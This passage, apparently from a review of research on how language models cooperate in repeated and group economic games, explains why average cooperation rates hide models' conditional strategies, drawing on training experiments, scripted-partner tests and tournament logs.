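An average of 50 per cent could come from five similar models or from a mixture of some that mostly cooperate and others that mostly defect. The models also spared cooperators, which helps narrow down the possibilities. Suppose a model plays tit-for-tat against another tit-for-tat player, and each episode is equally likely to start from any of the four states. The two players always cooperate if they start from mutual cooperation, always defect if they start from mutual defection, and alternate between cooperating and defecting if they start from either of the other two states. The model's expected cooperation rate is therefore 50 per cent.

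In this setup, a model that never defects against cooperators has an expected cooperation rate of at least 50 per cent, and its rate is higher if it sometimes cooperates after a defection. If all five runs followed this rule, an average of 50 per cent would therefore mean that all five played something close to tit-for-tat.

Other averages would be harder to interpret. Suppose several trained models face a partner that cooperates at random half the time, always cooperate after cooperation, and have an average cooperation rate of 75 per cent. Each model might forgive half of all defections, or half of the models might always cooperate while the other half play tit-for-tat. Anyone deploying one of these models would need to know which case applies, and could find out from the conditional probabilities for each run.

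About one in six of the early runs failed because the model never gave a permitted answer, and Tennant and colleagues excluded these from their analysis. The reported averages therefore describe the models' behaviour only when training worked.

### Whether the models learned the objective

A model that matches a reward in one game may not pursue the same goal in another, so Tennant and colleagues tested the models on four other games in the same format. The actions kept their order in the payoff table, but cooperation did not always lead to the best joint result.

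The table shows the average joint payoff if the model cooperates or defects against a random partner, calculated from the payoffs of each game.

| Game | Joint payoff from cooperating | Joint payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 |

Defective coordination is the only game that clearly separates a model that maximises joint payoff from one that always cooperates. Each player gets 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if they choose differently. The utilitarian models still cooperated almost every time. Against a random partner, cooperating gives the two players a combined average of 3 points less per round than defecting.

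Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models learned to favour cooperation because it was always best in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the moral purpose of the reward. They also say the models may have been unable to take the partner's last move into account. Either way, an evaluator who saw the models cooperate unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma and concluded that they valued joint welfare would have wrongly predicted their behaviour in the defective coordination game.

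The models may also have learned to prefer a particular label or position. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the labels used in training, the models trained on the game reward appeared very moral, and the morally trained models appeared worse. The game-reward models had learned to choose "action2" when it meant defection, and they kept choosing it when it meant cooperation.

The problem persisted when the actions had new labels, "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection. Most models behaved much the same when only the rows or only the columns of the payoff table changed order. But when both changed order, the models trained on the game reward chose cooperation as often as they had previously chosen defection. Cooperation was now in the bottom-left cell, where defection had been during training. An evaluator could detect such a preference for one cell by showing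 each model several versions of the table, but only if the results for each version were kept separate.

Previous training can also matter. Tennant and colleagues trained some models on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on the deontological reward for another 500. They then gave the models a prompt that mentioned a game and the other player's last move but no payoffs. These models returned defection more often than chance, while models trained only on the deontological reward returned cooperation more often than chance. Both groups finished training on the deontological reward, so that reward alone could not explain the difference. These results may also reflect a preference for one of the labels.

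An and Du (2026) argue in *MoralReason* that the similarity between the training and test games makes it hard to prove that the models generalised. They trained a different model, Qwen-3-4B, on written moral dilemmas with two possible actions, and tested it on dilemmas it had not seen. Labels showed whether each action agreed with utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics.

Those labels often overlap. In the test dilemmas, the action listed first matched the utilitarian answer in 58.5 per cent of cases, the deontological answer in 74.7 per cent and the virtue ethics answer in 71.5 per cent. A model that always chose the first action would therefore give the deontological answer about three quarters of the time without following any moral rule. Evaluators learn more about a model's objective from dilemmas where the frameworks' answers differ.

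### Utility functions in a sequential dilemma

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of correct answers. They calculated these answers as the best choices under a utility function. One version of the model learned the choices of *homo economicus*, which maximises its own payoff. Another learned those of *homo moralis*, which also considers what would happen if everyone behaved the same way.

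The games included a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. Lu and colleagues describe a strategy with three probabilities:

- *x*₁, the probability of cooperating when moving first
- *x*₂, the probability of cooperating after the first player cooperates
- *x*₃, the probability of cooperating after the first player defects

The response to provocation is *x*₃ − *x*₂.

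Recording the three probabilities separately helps distinguish what a player wants from what it expects. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a self-interested player always defects when moving second. Its expectations don't matter then, because it already knows the other player's move. When moving first, it may cooperate if it expects the other player to copy its move, since it would then get 3 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Its strategy in that case is (1,0,0), so its opening move looks cooperative even though it would exploit anyone who opened with cooperation.

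The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull give *homo moralis* this utility:

U = (1 − κ) × payoff against the actual partner + κ × payoff if the partner used the same strategy

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the player is equally likely to move first or second, and its partner usually opens with cooperation and copies the player's move when replying. If the player defects after cooperation instead of cooperating, it gains about 1 point on average against its actual partner, but it would lose 0.5 points on average if the partner used the same strategy. The player therefore cooperates after cooperation if κ is greater than about two thirds.

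The player responds to an opening defection by defecting. Two copies of a player that opens with cooperation never face an opening defection, so its reply to an opening defection does not affect the second part of the utility. The reply affects only the player's own payoff, which is higher if it defects. The resulting strategy is (1,1,0), a conditional cooperator.

The self-interested player with strategy (1,0,0) and the moral player with strategy (1,1,0) can have the same cooperation rate. Suppose each moves first in half of its games, and its partner defects whenever the partner moves first. Both players then cooperate when they move first and defect when they move second, so each has a cooperation rate of 50 per cent. If the partner opened with cooperation instead, the self-interested player would defect and the moral player would cooperate.

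These strategies are derived from the theory, not measured in the trained models. Lu and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated too much for a player concerned with its own payoff and responded little when incentives changed. Fine-tuning made its choices more consistent and closer to the intended preferences.

The two objectives also led to different choices outside these games, but only under some conditions. Lu and colleagues asked the models about self-driving cars that might have to sacrifice some people to save others. Both fine-tuned models answered that a car should save more lives. The self-interested model's stated willingness to buy such a car fell if family members were at risk, while the moral model's did not. An evaluator who asked only whether a car should save more lives would have missed this difference.

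In a pricing game, two competing firms earn more if they both keep prices high, but their customers pay more. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, GPT-4o without the special training set the highest prices, followed by the self-interested model and then the moral model. When the prompt emphasised competition, the moral model set prices below the level that self-interested firms would reach in equilibrium. If an evaluator counted high prices as cooperation between the firms, the moral model would have the lowest cooperation rate.

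### Larger models that already cooperate

It is even harder to infer the reward from a cooperation rate when a model cooperates almost all the time before training. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) adapted the deontological training to larger models, including Gemma-2-27B (about 27 billion parameters). The models again played with a tit-for-tat partner. One reward added a moral score for the model's actions to its game payoff, and another added a separate language model's score for its moral reasoning. For comparison, Singh also trained models on random rewards.

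Gemma-2-27B cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds before this training. The table shows its cooperation rate during training.

| Reward | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Moral score for actions | 97.6% |
| Moral score for reasoning | 98.3% |
| Random, first version | 95.4% |
| Random, second version | 95.8% |

The moral rewards produced slightly higher rates than the random ones, but all four rates were within 3 percentage points of each other. The model defected so rarely that the moral score for actions applied in only 10 of 3,040 responses. The experiment had no utilitarian reward, so it does not show whether larger deontological and utilitarian models would also respond differently to defection.

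The choice of reward had a much larger effect when Singh gave the models 205 written moral scenarios, with and without instructions to set ethics aside. Singh scored the choices on a scale where higher numbers were less ethical. On average, the instructions raised the score by 0.175 for the untrained model and by 0.168 and 0.177 for the randomly rewarded models, but by only 0.045 for the model rewarded for moral actions and 0.030 for the model rewarded for moral reasoning.

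## Experiments with scripted partners

An experimenter can have a model play a game against a program that follows a fixed rule, then against a program that follows a different rule. If nothing else about the game changes, any difference in the model's average behaviour beyond sampling error is its response to the partner. By contrast, a questionnaire describes a partner's moves to the model, and a training experiment changes the model itself.

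The experimenter's control over provocation depends on the partner's script. If the partner always defects, or cooperates at random with a set probability, its moves don't depend on the agent's, so the experimenter decides how often it provokes the agent. Tit-for-tat gives the experimenter less control because its defections depend on the agent's moves.

### A group game with a shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared self-play with scripted partners in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, players put 0, 2 or 4 units each into a shared pool, then see all six contributions. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, players keep what they did not contribute. If it falls short, there is a probability *p* that all six lose everything they have left.

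If all six players split the target equally, each pays 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. The two amounts are equal when the risk *p* is 50 per cent, so the group earns more by paying nothing when the risk is lower and by paying exactly 120 when it is higher.

The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They played 3,950 games: 1,450 in self-play under various prompts, 1,000 with one model and five scripted partners, and 1,500 with two models in the same group. In each scripted game, all five partners followed the same rule: always give 0, always give 2, always give 4, or copy the group. The model was not told in the prompt that its partners were programs.

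Each copying partner gave 2 in the first round. In later rounds, it gave the permitted amount closest to the average of what the other five players (the model and four more copying partners) had given in the previous round. That average was 1.6, 2 or 2.4, depending on whether the model had given 0, 2 or 4. The closest permitted amount was always 2, so the copying partners gave 2 in every round regardless of what the model did.

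### Contributions to each type of partner

The table shows the average number of units, out of 40, that each model contributed over a whole game. All columns average over risks of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The last column is the average of the four scripted columns.

| Model | Self-play | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners copy | Partners give 4 | All scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
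| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 32.9 | 30.9 |

In self-play, Claude, Gemini and Luna contribute amounts within about one unit of each other. Gemini contributes nearly twice as much as Claude when their partners give nothing, and Claude contributes more than three times as much as Luna when their partners always give 4.

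When partners always give 0, contributing nothing is most profitable because one player cannot reach the target alone. It is also most profitable when partners always give 4, because they reach the target without help. Yet the model contributed something in every one of these 500 games. When partners give 2, the most profitable total rises from 0 to 20 once the risk passes 50 per cent, but no model's average changed by more than 2 units between low and high risk.

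These totals depend both on how a model responds to its partners and on when it decides to stop giving. Partners who always give 4 reach the target by the end of round 6. With partners who give nothing, the target is usually out of reach by then, even if everyone gives 4 from then on. Once the target has been met or is out of reach, further contributions cannot help anyone, whatever the model believes about its partners. The next table therefore separates the units each model gave before the outcome was settled from those it gave afterward.

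| Model | Before, partners give 0 | Before, partners give 4 | After, partners give 0 | After, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude gave more to generous partners. Gemini gave them slightly less, but six rounds at 2 units would come to 12, so it mostly kept to its default and stopped when further contributions were pointless. Luna gave less than 12 units in both cases. It contributed most with partners who gave 2, where its own contributions decided whether the group succeeded. This pattern resembles the hump-shaped tables that six of the students in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment filled in.

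Qwen gave the most to partners who gave nothing, and it kept giving about 3 units a round after the target was out of reach. The prompt listed all earlier contributions but not their sum, so Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic errors may explain some of the contributions models made after the group met its target.

Grok's contributions depended mainly on its own first move, made before it saw any of its partners' moves. It first gave 4 in 103 of its 200 scripted games and 2 in the rest, and then mostly repeated that amount. The first move accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in its totals, and the type of partner for only 2 per cent. In the 50 games with partners who always gave 2, Grok gave 2 in every round of 24 games and 4 in every round of another 24, so its average total of 29.9 was far from its actual total in nearly all of them.

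### Pooling over partner types

Across all the scripted games, Claude gave an average of 16.3 units and Gemini 16.2, both about 41 per cent of what they could have given. Reporting only these averages would hide the models' opposite responses to their partners. Claude gave 7.5 units more to partners who always gave 4 than to partners who gave nothing, while Gemini gave 3 units less to those who always gave 4. Each model's difference had the same sign at all five risk levels, although Gemini's was only 0.2 units at a risk of 30 per cent.

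The responses cancel out as in the earlier example with two partners, though Gemini's is much weaker than Claude's. The tie holds without the copying partners, who behaved like the partners who always gave 2; the averages are then 14.7 and 14.9. But an evaluator would rank Gemini as more cooperative after using only partners who gave nothing, and Claude after using only partners who always gave 4.

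Pooling also makes Qwen look more cooperative than it was. Its average of 21.6 is above the fair share and second only to Grok's, but much of that comes from games in which its contributions could not affect the outcome. Its contributions did matter when its partners always gave 2. In 47 of those 50 games, Qwen gave 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its group missed the target by exactly 2 units.

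### Why self-play cannot separate a habit from a conditional rule

Suppose one agent always gives 2, and another gives 2 in the first round and then copies the group. If six copies of either agent play together, every contribution in the log is 2. The copying agent would respond to a partner that gave nothing, but it never meets one in self-play. Gemini's self-play logs are also almost entirely 2s, since it gave 2 in every round in 99.7 per cent of the seats it filled.

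Data from a mix of partners can leave the same ambiguity if most of them behave alike. The rule "always give 2" predicts 96 per cent of the 28,400 decisions that Gemini made with the original prompt, and the copying rule predicts 95 per cent. The two rules make sharply different predictions only when a partner gives something other than 2. Gemini gave about 2 units a round to both extreme types of partner until the outcome was settled, so it was not copying them.

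Self-play also changes the partners whenever the evaluator changes the model. A model that gives little faces five copies that give little, so a comparison between two models reflects both each model's own policy and how its partners behave.

Copies of a model can also fail together where the same model would succeed with other partners. Luna skipped its last contribution in 53 per cent of cases where the others could reach the target without it, but in only 2 per cent of cases where its contribution was necessary. With five partners who always gave 2, its group reached the target in 49 of 50 games, compared with 77 of 100 in self-play at positive risk. When six Lunas entered the last round slightly ahead of schedule, the target was reachable without any one copy's contribution, and only 27 per cent of those groups succeeded, compared with 92 per cent of groups exactly on schedule.

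Experimenters can learn more from self-play by changing the incentives. At zero risk, a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody, but every model except Luna still gave about as much as it did at other risk levels. When the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's fell from 20.0 to 1.4, while Grok's barely changed.

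Claude and Gemini could also usually say which choice paid more. At a risk of 10 per cent, both always said, when asked separately, that giving nothing had the higher average payoff, yet they still contributed about 20 units. Risk aversion could explain these contributions when the risk is above zero, since a cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a gamble on 40, but it cannot explain contributions at zero risk.

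### Graded hostility in two-player games

Testing a model only against partners that always cooperate or always defect can miss where its behaviour changes. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three then-current models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against partners that cooperated at random, with probabilities ranging from 0 to 1. Each pairing played 100 games of 100 rounds.

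All three models cooperated more as their partners did, but in different patterns:

- Llama 2 almost never cooperated until its partner did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Its cooperation then rose steeply, fastest when the partner cooperated in 60 to 70 per cent of rounds.
- Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time with every partner that ever defected, and nearly always with a partner that never did.
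- GPT-3.5 cooperated 20 to 40 per cent of the time with mostly hostile partners, and did not reach full cooperation even with a partner that always cooperated.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 treated a partner that defected one time in ten very differently, but they would look much alike if tested only at the two extremes of hostility. Since a random partner never reacts to the model's moves, defecting earns the most points at every level of hostility. Llama 3's low cooperation is therefore a good strategy for earning points, and it doesn't show how the model would treat a partner that could reciprocate.

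The length of the game mattered too. When the prompt gave Llama 2 the whole history against a partner that always defected, the model switched to defection after 5 to 10 rounds, drifted back towards cooperation, and cooperated fully after round 50. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. A short test with the full history would not have shown the return to cooperation, and an average over all 100 rounds would have hidden both changes.

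### Matching a partner's moves

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games in neutral and morally charged settings. In one of the moral settings, for example, the players are rival companies that can violate their users' privacy to gain customers. Each model faced a partner that always cooperated and a partner that always defected. Besides cooperation rates, they reported how closely each model's moves matched its partner's previous ones, which reveals differences that similar cooperation rates hide.

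With these two partners, the matching rate gives the response to provocation. A model matches a constant cooperator by cooperating and a constant defector by defecting. If *c* and *d* are its cooperation rates with the two partners, and each partner counts equally, then

matching rate = (*c* + 1 − *d*) / 2

so the response to provocation, *d* − *c*, equals 1 − 2 × the matching rate. The table applies this to four of the models.

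| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Response, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Response, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | −0.53 | 55.8% | −0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | +0.12 | 76.3% | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | −0.29 | 68.1% | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0 | 7.9% | −0.11 |

In the neutral setting, Claude and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same cooperation rate. The formula implies that Claude cooperated about 60 per cent of the time with the cooperator and 8 per cent with the defector, compared with about 27 and 39 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are approximate because the matching rate omits the first round and the averages combine two kinds of game. GPT-4o-mini also cooperated only slightly more with the defector, so the figures are better evidence that it hardly reacted to its partner than that it rewarded defection.

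The moral settings made both models cooperate more but did not much change how they responded to their partners. Claude cooperated far more often but remained just as sensitive to its partner.

Averaging over games can hide further differences. Backmann and colleagues tested models in a setting about environmentally harmful production. In a public goods game, DeepSeek-R1 adjusted to a partner that always defected, but in the prisoner's dilemma it defected whatever its partner did. Claude matched the defecting partner in both games.

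### Partners that change their rule

A scripted partner can also change strategy partway through a game. Singh and colleagues had language models play against 240 classical strategies in games of 50 rounds or of uncertain length. In separate games, the partner switched strategy once. When it switched from cooperation to defection, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered.

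The experiment's comparison with people is less reliable. Its table gives an adjustment time of 3.7 rounds for the models and 5.4 for the humans, but the text describes the models as slower. Only ten people took part. Counting the rounds until cooperation recovers is also a doubtful measure of adaptation when the partner has begun to defect for good, because a player that resumes cooperating quickly is soon exploited again.

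Comparing a model's play before and after its partner changes rules also mixes the effect of that change with the effect of time. Llama 2 went back to cooperating with a partner that always defected, which shows that a model can change course even when its partner doesn't. Experimenters can separate the two effects by also running matching games in which the partner keeps its first rule, then comparing the same rounds in both sets of games.

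Even a correct measurement of how a model responds doesn't explain why it responds that way. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and a co-author (2026) studied this question with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five partners: always cooperate, always defect, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and included a statement that the game would probably continue. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers measured the probabilities the model assigned to each type of partner and to each move.

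When its partner always cooperated, the model gradually became confident about the partner's type and then exploited the partner. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23. It also came to defect against tit-for-tat, but often because it misidentified tit-for-tat as a partner that always defects. The model's final identification was wrong in almost half of the tit-for-tat rounds. In 94.6 per cent of these, it had favoured the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

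The mistake is understandable, because once both players are defecting, tit-for-tat looks like a constant defector until the model tries cooperating. An evaluator who saw only the defections might conclude that the model was acting selfishly toward both partners. But only its defections against the cooperator fit a selfish aim, since defecting against tit-for-tat lowered its score.

### Being ahead or behind

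None of these experiments varies who is ahead by giving players unequal endowments or payoffs, so they do not establish whether language models respond to inequality in opposite directions. Inequality can matter in the group game. Huynh and colleagues cite work in which it changed how often human groups reached the target.

The scripted partners created inequality as a side effect, because the group member who has contributed least at any point has the most money left. Every model except Grok gave 2 in the first round of every scripted game. This put it ahead of partners who always gave 4 and permanently behind partners who gave nothing. Claude gave 7.5 units more when ahead than when behind, and Gemini gave 3 units less.

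Those differences could equally be responses to the partners' generosity, because that generosity and the model's position relative to its partners never vary separately. An experimenter could separate them by starting the model with 60 units and its partners with 40. If the partners gave nothing, the model would stay ahead as long as it contributed fewer than 20 units. A comparison group in which all six players started with 60 would show whether any change came from the lead or from having more money.

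### Partners and states that scripts leave out

Some players contribute early in the hope that others will follow. This cannot work when the partners follow a fixed script, and the results don't show whether the agent hoped it would. The contributions that models made before the outcome was settled may partly have been attempts to encourage their partners to contribute, or to find out how they behaved.

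Games between different models provide a partial check on the scripted results. Grok often gave 4 units a round, so a single player beside five Groks was in a similar position to one beside the most generous script. Luna contributed an average of 10.5 units beside the Groks and 4.5 beside the script, compared with 14.6 and 10.9 for Gemini, 16.1 and 15.3 for Claude, and 20.8 and 20.4 for Qwen. The models ranked in the same order in both settings, but Luna gave more than twice as much beside the Groks as beside the script.

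Fixed scripts also omit many histories. A partner that gives the same amount in every round never repairs a broken agreement, so it cannot be used to test whether the model would forgive. In the group game, no script contributed for several rounds and then stopped, although Qwen usually stopped in the tenth round. When one Qwen joined five Geminis, the group reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while six Geminis always reached it. Gemini had no time to respond to a missed contribution in the last round. A script that stopped contributing in round five and resumed in round seven would test whether Gemini makes up the shortfall and whether it changes its behaviour again once the contributions resume.

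## Evidence from tournament and network logs

In a tournament, the players' moves determine which states each agent faces, so an analyst has to estimate the conditional probabilities from whatever states occur. If most players cooperate, most of the log consists of replies to mutual cooperation.

### Seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments and recorded 31,949 of their decisions. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models knew the fixed probability that a game would end after each round, and no game went beyond 30 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers listed up to 20 earlier rounds, told the model to maximise its total score, and asked for a short explanation followed by a move.

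Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every agent played every other agent once. Strategies that scored above average tended to gain copies for the next phase, and the others tended to lose them. Six tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten programmed strategies and two models. The programs included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, a player that moved at random, and a "Bayesian" player that guessed its partner's strategy and played the best reply. One of the six put a random player back into the population in every phase, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call mutation. The seventh began with four copies each of three models, the Bayesian player and the random player.

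| Tournament | Chance of ending after each round | Decisions by models | Gemini | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic models | 10% | 4,229 | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| Basic models | 25% | 1,800 | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Advanced models | 10% | 5,290 | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Advanced models | 25% | 1,729 | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Advanced models | 75% | 1,572 | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| Advanced models, mutation | 10% | 4,974 | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
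| Three models | 10% | 12,355 | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

The last three columns give cooperation rates. The basic models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the advanced ones were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last tournament also included Claude 3 Haiku.

Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated the four conditional probabilities from all of a model's decisions after the opening round, and they call these probabilities its strategic fingerprint. Each one averages over all partners and phases, and over everything else in the 20 rounds of history, so Pal and colleagues' objection to such estimates applies here.

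### How two models reached the same rate

In the three-model tournament, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had cooperation rates of 95.7 and 95.8 per cent. Their fingerprints were much further apart.

| Player | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
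| Bayesian program | 0.996 | 0.036 | 0.480 | 0.035 |

Claude was about twice as likely as GPT-4o-mini to return to cooperation after exploiting its partner, and more than twice as likely after mutual defection. These differences hardly affect the cooperation rate, because the states in which they appear were rare. The published figures are enough to estimate how rare. Let *x* be the share of decisions that followed anything other than mutual cooperation, and let *m* be the model's average cooperation in those decisions. Ignoring opening moves,

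rate = (1 − *x*) × P(C|CC) + *x* × *m*

and therefore

*x* = (P(C|CC) − rate) / (P(C|CC) − *m*)

The value of *m* is unknown but must lie between the lowest and highest of the other three probabilities. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest is 0.163, which gives *x* = 0.039/0.833 = 4.7 per cent, and the highest is 0.473, which gives *x* = 0.039/0.523 = 7.5 per cent. The same calculation for Claude gives 0.029/0.590 = 4.9 per cent and 0.029/0.340 = 8.5 per cent. So only about 5 to 9 per cent of the two models' decisions can have followed a round in which somebody defected.

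Leaving out the opening moves makes little difference. Games in this tournament lasted 9.6 rounds on average, so about a tenth of all moves were opening moves. If both models always opened by cooperating, their rates over the remaining moves were slightly lower than the published ones, and the range becomes 5 to 10 per cent.

The models also differed after mutual cooperation, when GPT-4o-mini defected less often than Claude. In every 1,000 decisions, GPT-4o-mini defected about 43 times and Claude about 42 times. About 4 of GPT-4o-mini's defections followed mutual cooperation, compared with 12 of Claude's, leaving 39 and 30 in the other three states. Claude broke off cooperation three times as often but was quicker to restore it, so the two models' overall defection rates were nearly equal.

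A small difference in a common state can therefore affect the cooperation rate about as much as a large difference in a rare one. If GPT-4o-mini had met the same states but used Claude's probabilities after CD, DC and DD, its cooperation rate would have risen by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Using Claude's probability after CC, which is only 0.009 lower, would have reduced the rate by more than 0.8 points. If all four states were equally common, the two models' rates would be 0.49 and 0.66.

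Both models responded to provocation in the same direction. After cooperating, they were less likely to cooperate again if their partner had defected, with a response of −0.52 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.36 for Claude. After defecting, the responses were −0.16 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.25 for Claude. The cooperation rate hid a difference in how readily each model forgave, and GPT-4o-mini was stricter than Claude only after it had cooperated.

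Claude and GPT-4o-mini each started with four copies, and after selection Claude had five and GPT-4o-mini three. Payne and Alloui-Cros connect this result to Claude's greater willingness to restore cooperation. A single tournament is weak evidence for that explanation, but the cooperation rates alone gave no reason to expect a difference.

### How many decisions the estimates rest on

Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report how many decisions fell in each state. Rough counts can be worked out from their population tables, because each agent played every other agent once per phase. GPT-4o-mini had 4, 5, 5, 3 and 3 copies in the five phases, and each copy played 19 games, so it filled 380 seats. At 9.6 rounds a game, that is about 3,640 decisions, of which 3,260 came after the opening. (Applied to all three models, the method predicts 12,372 decisions, close to the 12,355 in the log.)

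GPT-4o-mini cooperated 95.7 per cent of the time and defected about 156 times. The game continued after roughly nine in ten of those defections, so about 140 of its decisions followed its own defections. If half of these decisions followed DC and half DD, the fingerprint implies that it defected again in about 106 of them. Another 12 defections followed mutual cooperation. If it never opened with a defection, the remaining 38 followed CD. Since it defected 52.7 per cent of the time after CD, it would have been in CD about 72 times.

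GPT-4o-mini's estimates for the three less common outcomes (CD, DC and DD) are therefore each based on about 70 decisions, out of more than 3,000. A different split between DC and DD would change these figures, but the CD count cannot be much above 90.

Roughly half of GPT-4o-mini's decisions that did not follow mutual cooperation came from games against the random player. Only 26 of its 380 seats (7 per cent) were opposite that player, but the random player defected in half of its moves, so at least half of GPT-4o-mini's decisions after the opening in those games followed a defection. These made up at least 3.4 per cent of all its decisions after the opening. The other half of the decisions that did not follow mutual cooperation came from games with other models and the Bayesian player.

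Selection made the shortage worse. The random player scored badly, so it fell from four copies in the first phase to one in each of the next two and then disappeared. Sixteen of GPT-4o-mini's 26 games against it were in the first phase. Later phases lengthened the log but added few decisions that could distinguish one model from another.

### Exploiting and being exploited

The fingerprints also allow a limited comparison of how a model behaves when ahead and when behind. The response to inequality in the last round is P(C|DC), the probability that the agent cooperates after outscoring its partner, minus P(C|CD), the probability that it cooperates after its partner outscored it. Payne and Alloui-Cros did not condition on total scores, so this difference does not separate inequality from provocation.

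| Tournament | Model | After CD | After DC | Response to last-round inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ending | GPT-4o-mini | 0.155 | 0.333 | +0.18 |
| 25% ending | GPT-4o-mini | 0.185 | 0.559 | +0.37 |
| 10% ending, mutation | GPT-4o-mini | 0.234 | 0.451 | +0.22 |
| Three models | GPT-4o-mini | 0.473 | 0.323 | −0.15 |
| 10% ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.034 | 0.202 | +0.17 |
| 25% ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.017 | 0.128 | +0.11 |
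| 10% ending, mutation | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.110 | 0.188 | +0.08 |
| Three models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.091 | 0.159 | +0.07 |
| Three models | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.626 | 0.647 | +0.02 |

In the first three tournaments, GPT-4o-mini cooperated more after exploiting its partner (DC) than after its partner had exploited it. Its overall cooperation rate stayed between 87.1 and 87.6 per cent, while its cooperation rate after DC ranged from 0.333 to 0.559. In the three-model tournament, it cooperated more after being exploited. That tournament used the same model, prompt and probability of ending as the first 10 per cent tournament, so the difference must be due to the other players or to chance.

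Chance could explain the negative sign. With about 70 decisions in each state, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on a difference of −0.15 is about 0.16, and the true margin is wider because moves within one game are not independent. GPT-4o-mini may have treated the two situations alike in that tournament.

The change between the tournaments is harder to dismiss. Cooperation after CD tripled, while cooperation after DC was nearly the same, at 0.333 in one tournament and 0.323 in the other. The same counting method gives about 100 decisions after CD in the earlier tournament, so the rise of 0.32 has a margin of error of about 0.14.

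Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so their estimates are subject to chance variation between runs as well as sampling error within a tournament. Comparing the tournaments with and without mutation gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. Both models were more forgiving with mutation. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this to the constant presence of a random player, but their population tables imply that both models met one in about 5 per cent of their games in either tournament. Players that defect without provocation (the random player, one that alternates, and two that include a defection in their first two moves) made up 18 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's partners in both. Its cooperation still differed between the two tournaments by 0.08 after CD and by 0.12 after DC. Some of that may reflect other changes in the population, such as a smaller share of Bayesian players.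 A rise of 0.32 is several times larger than these differences.

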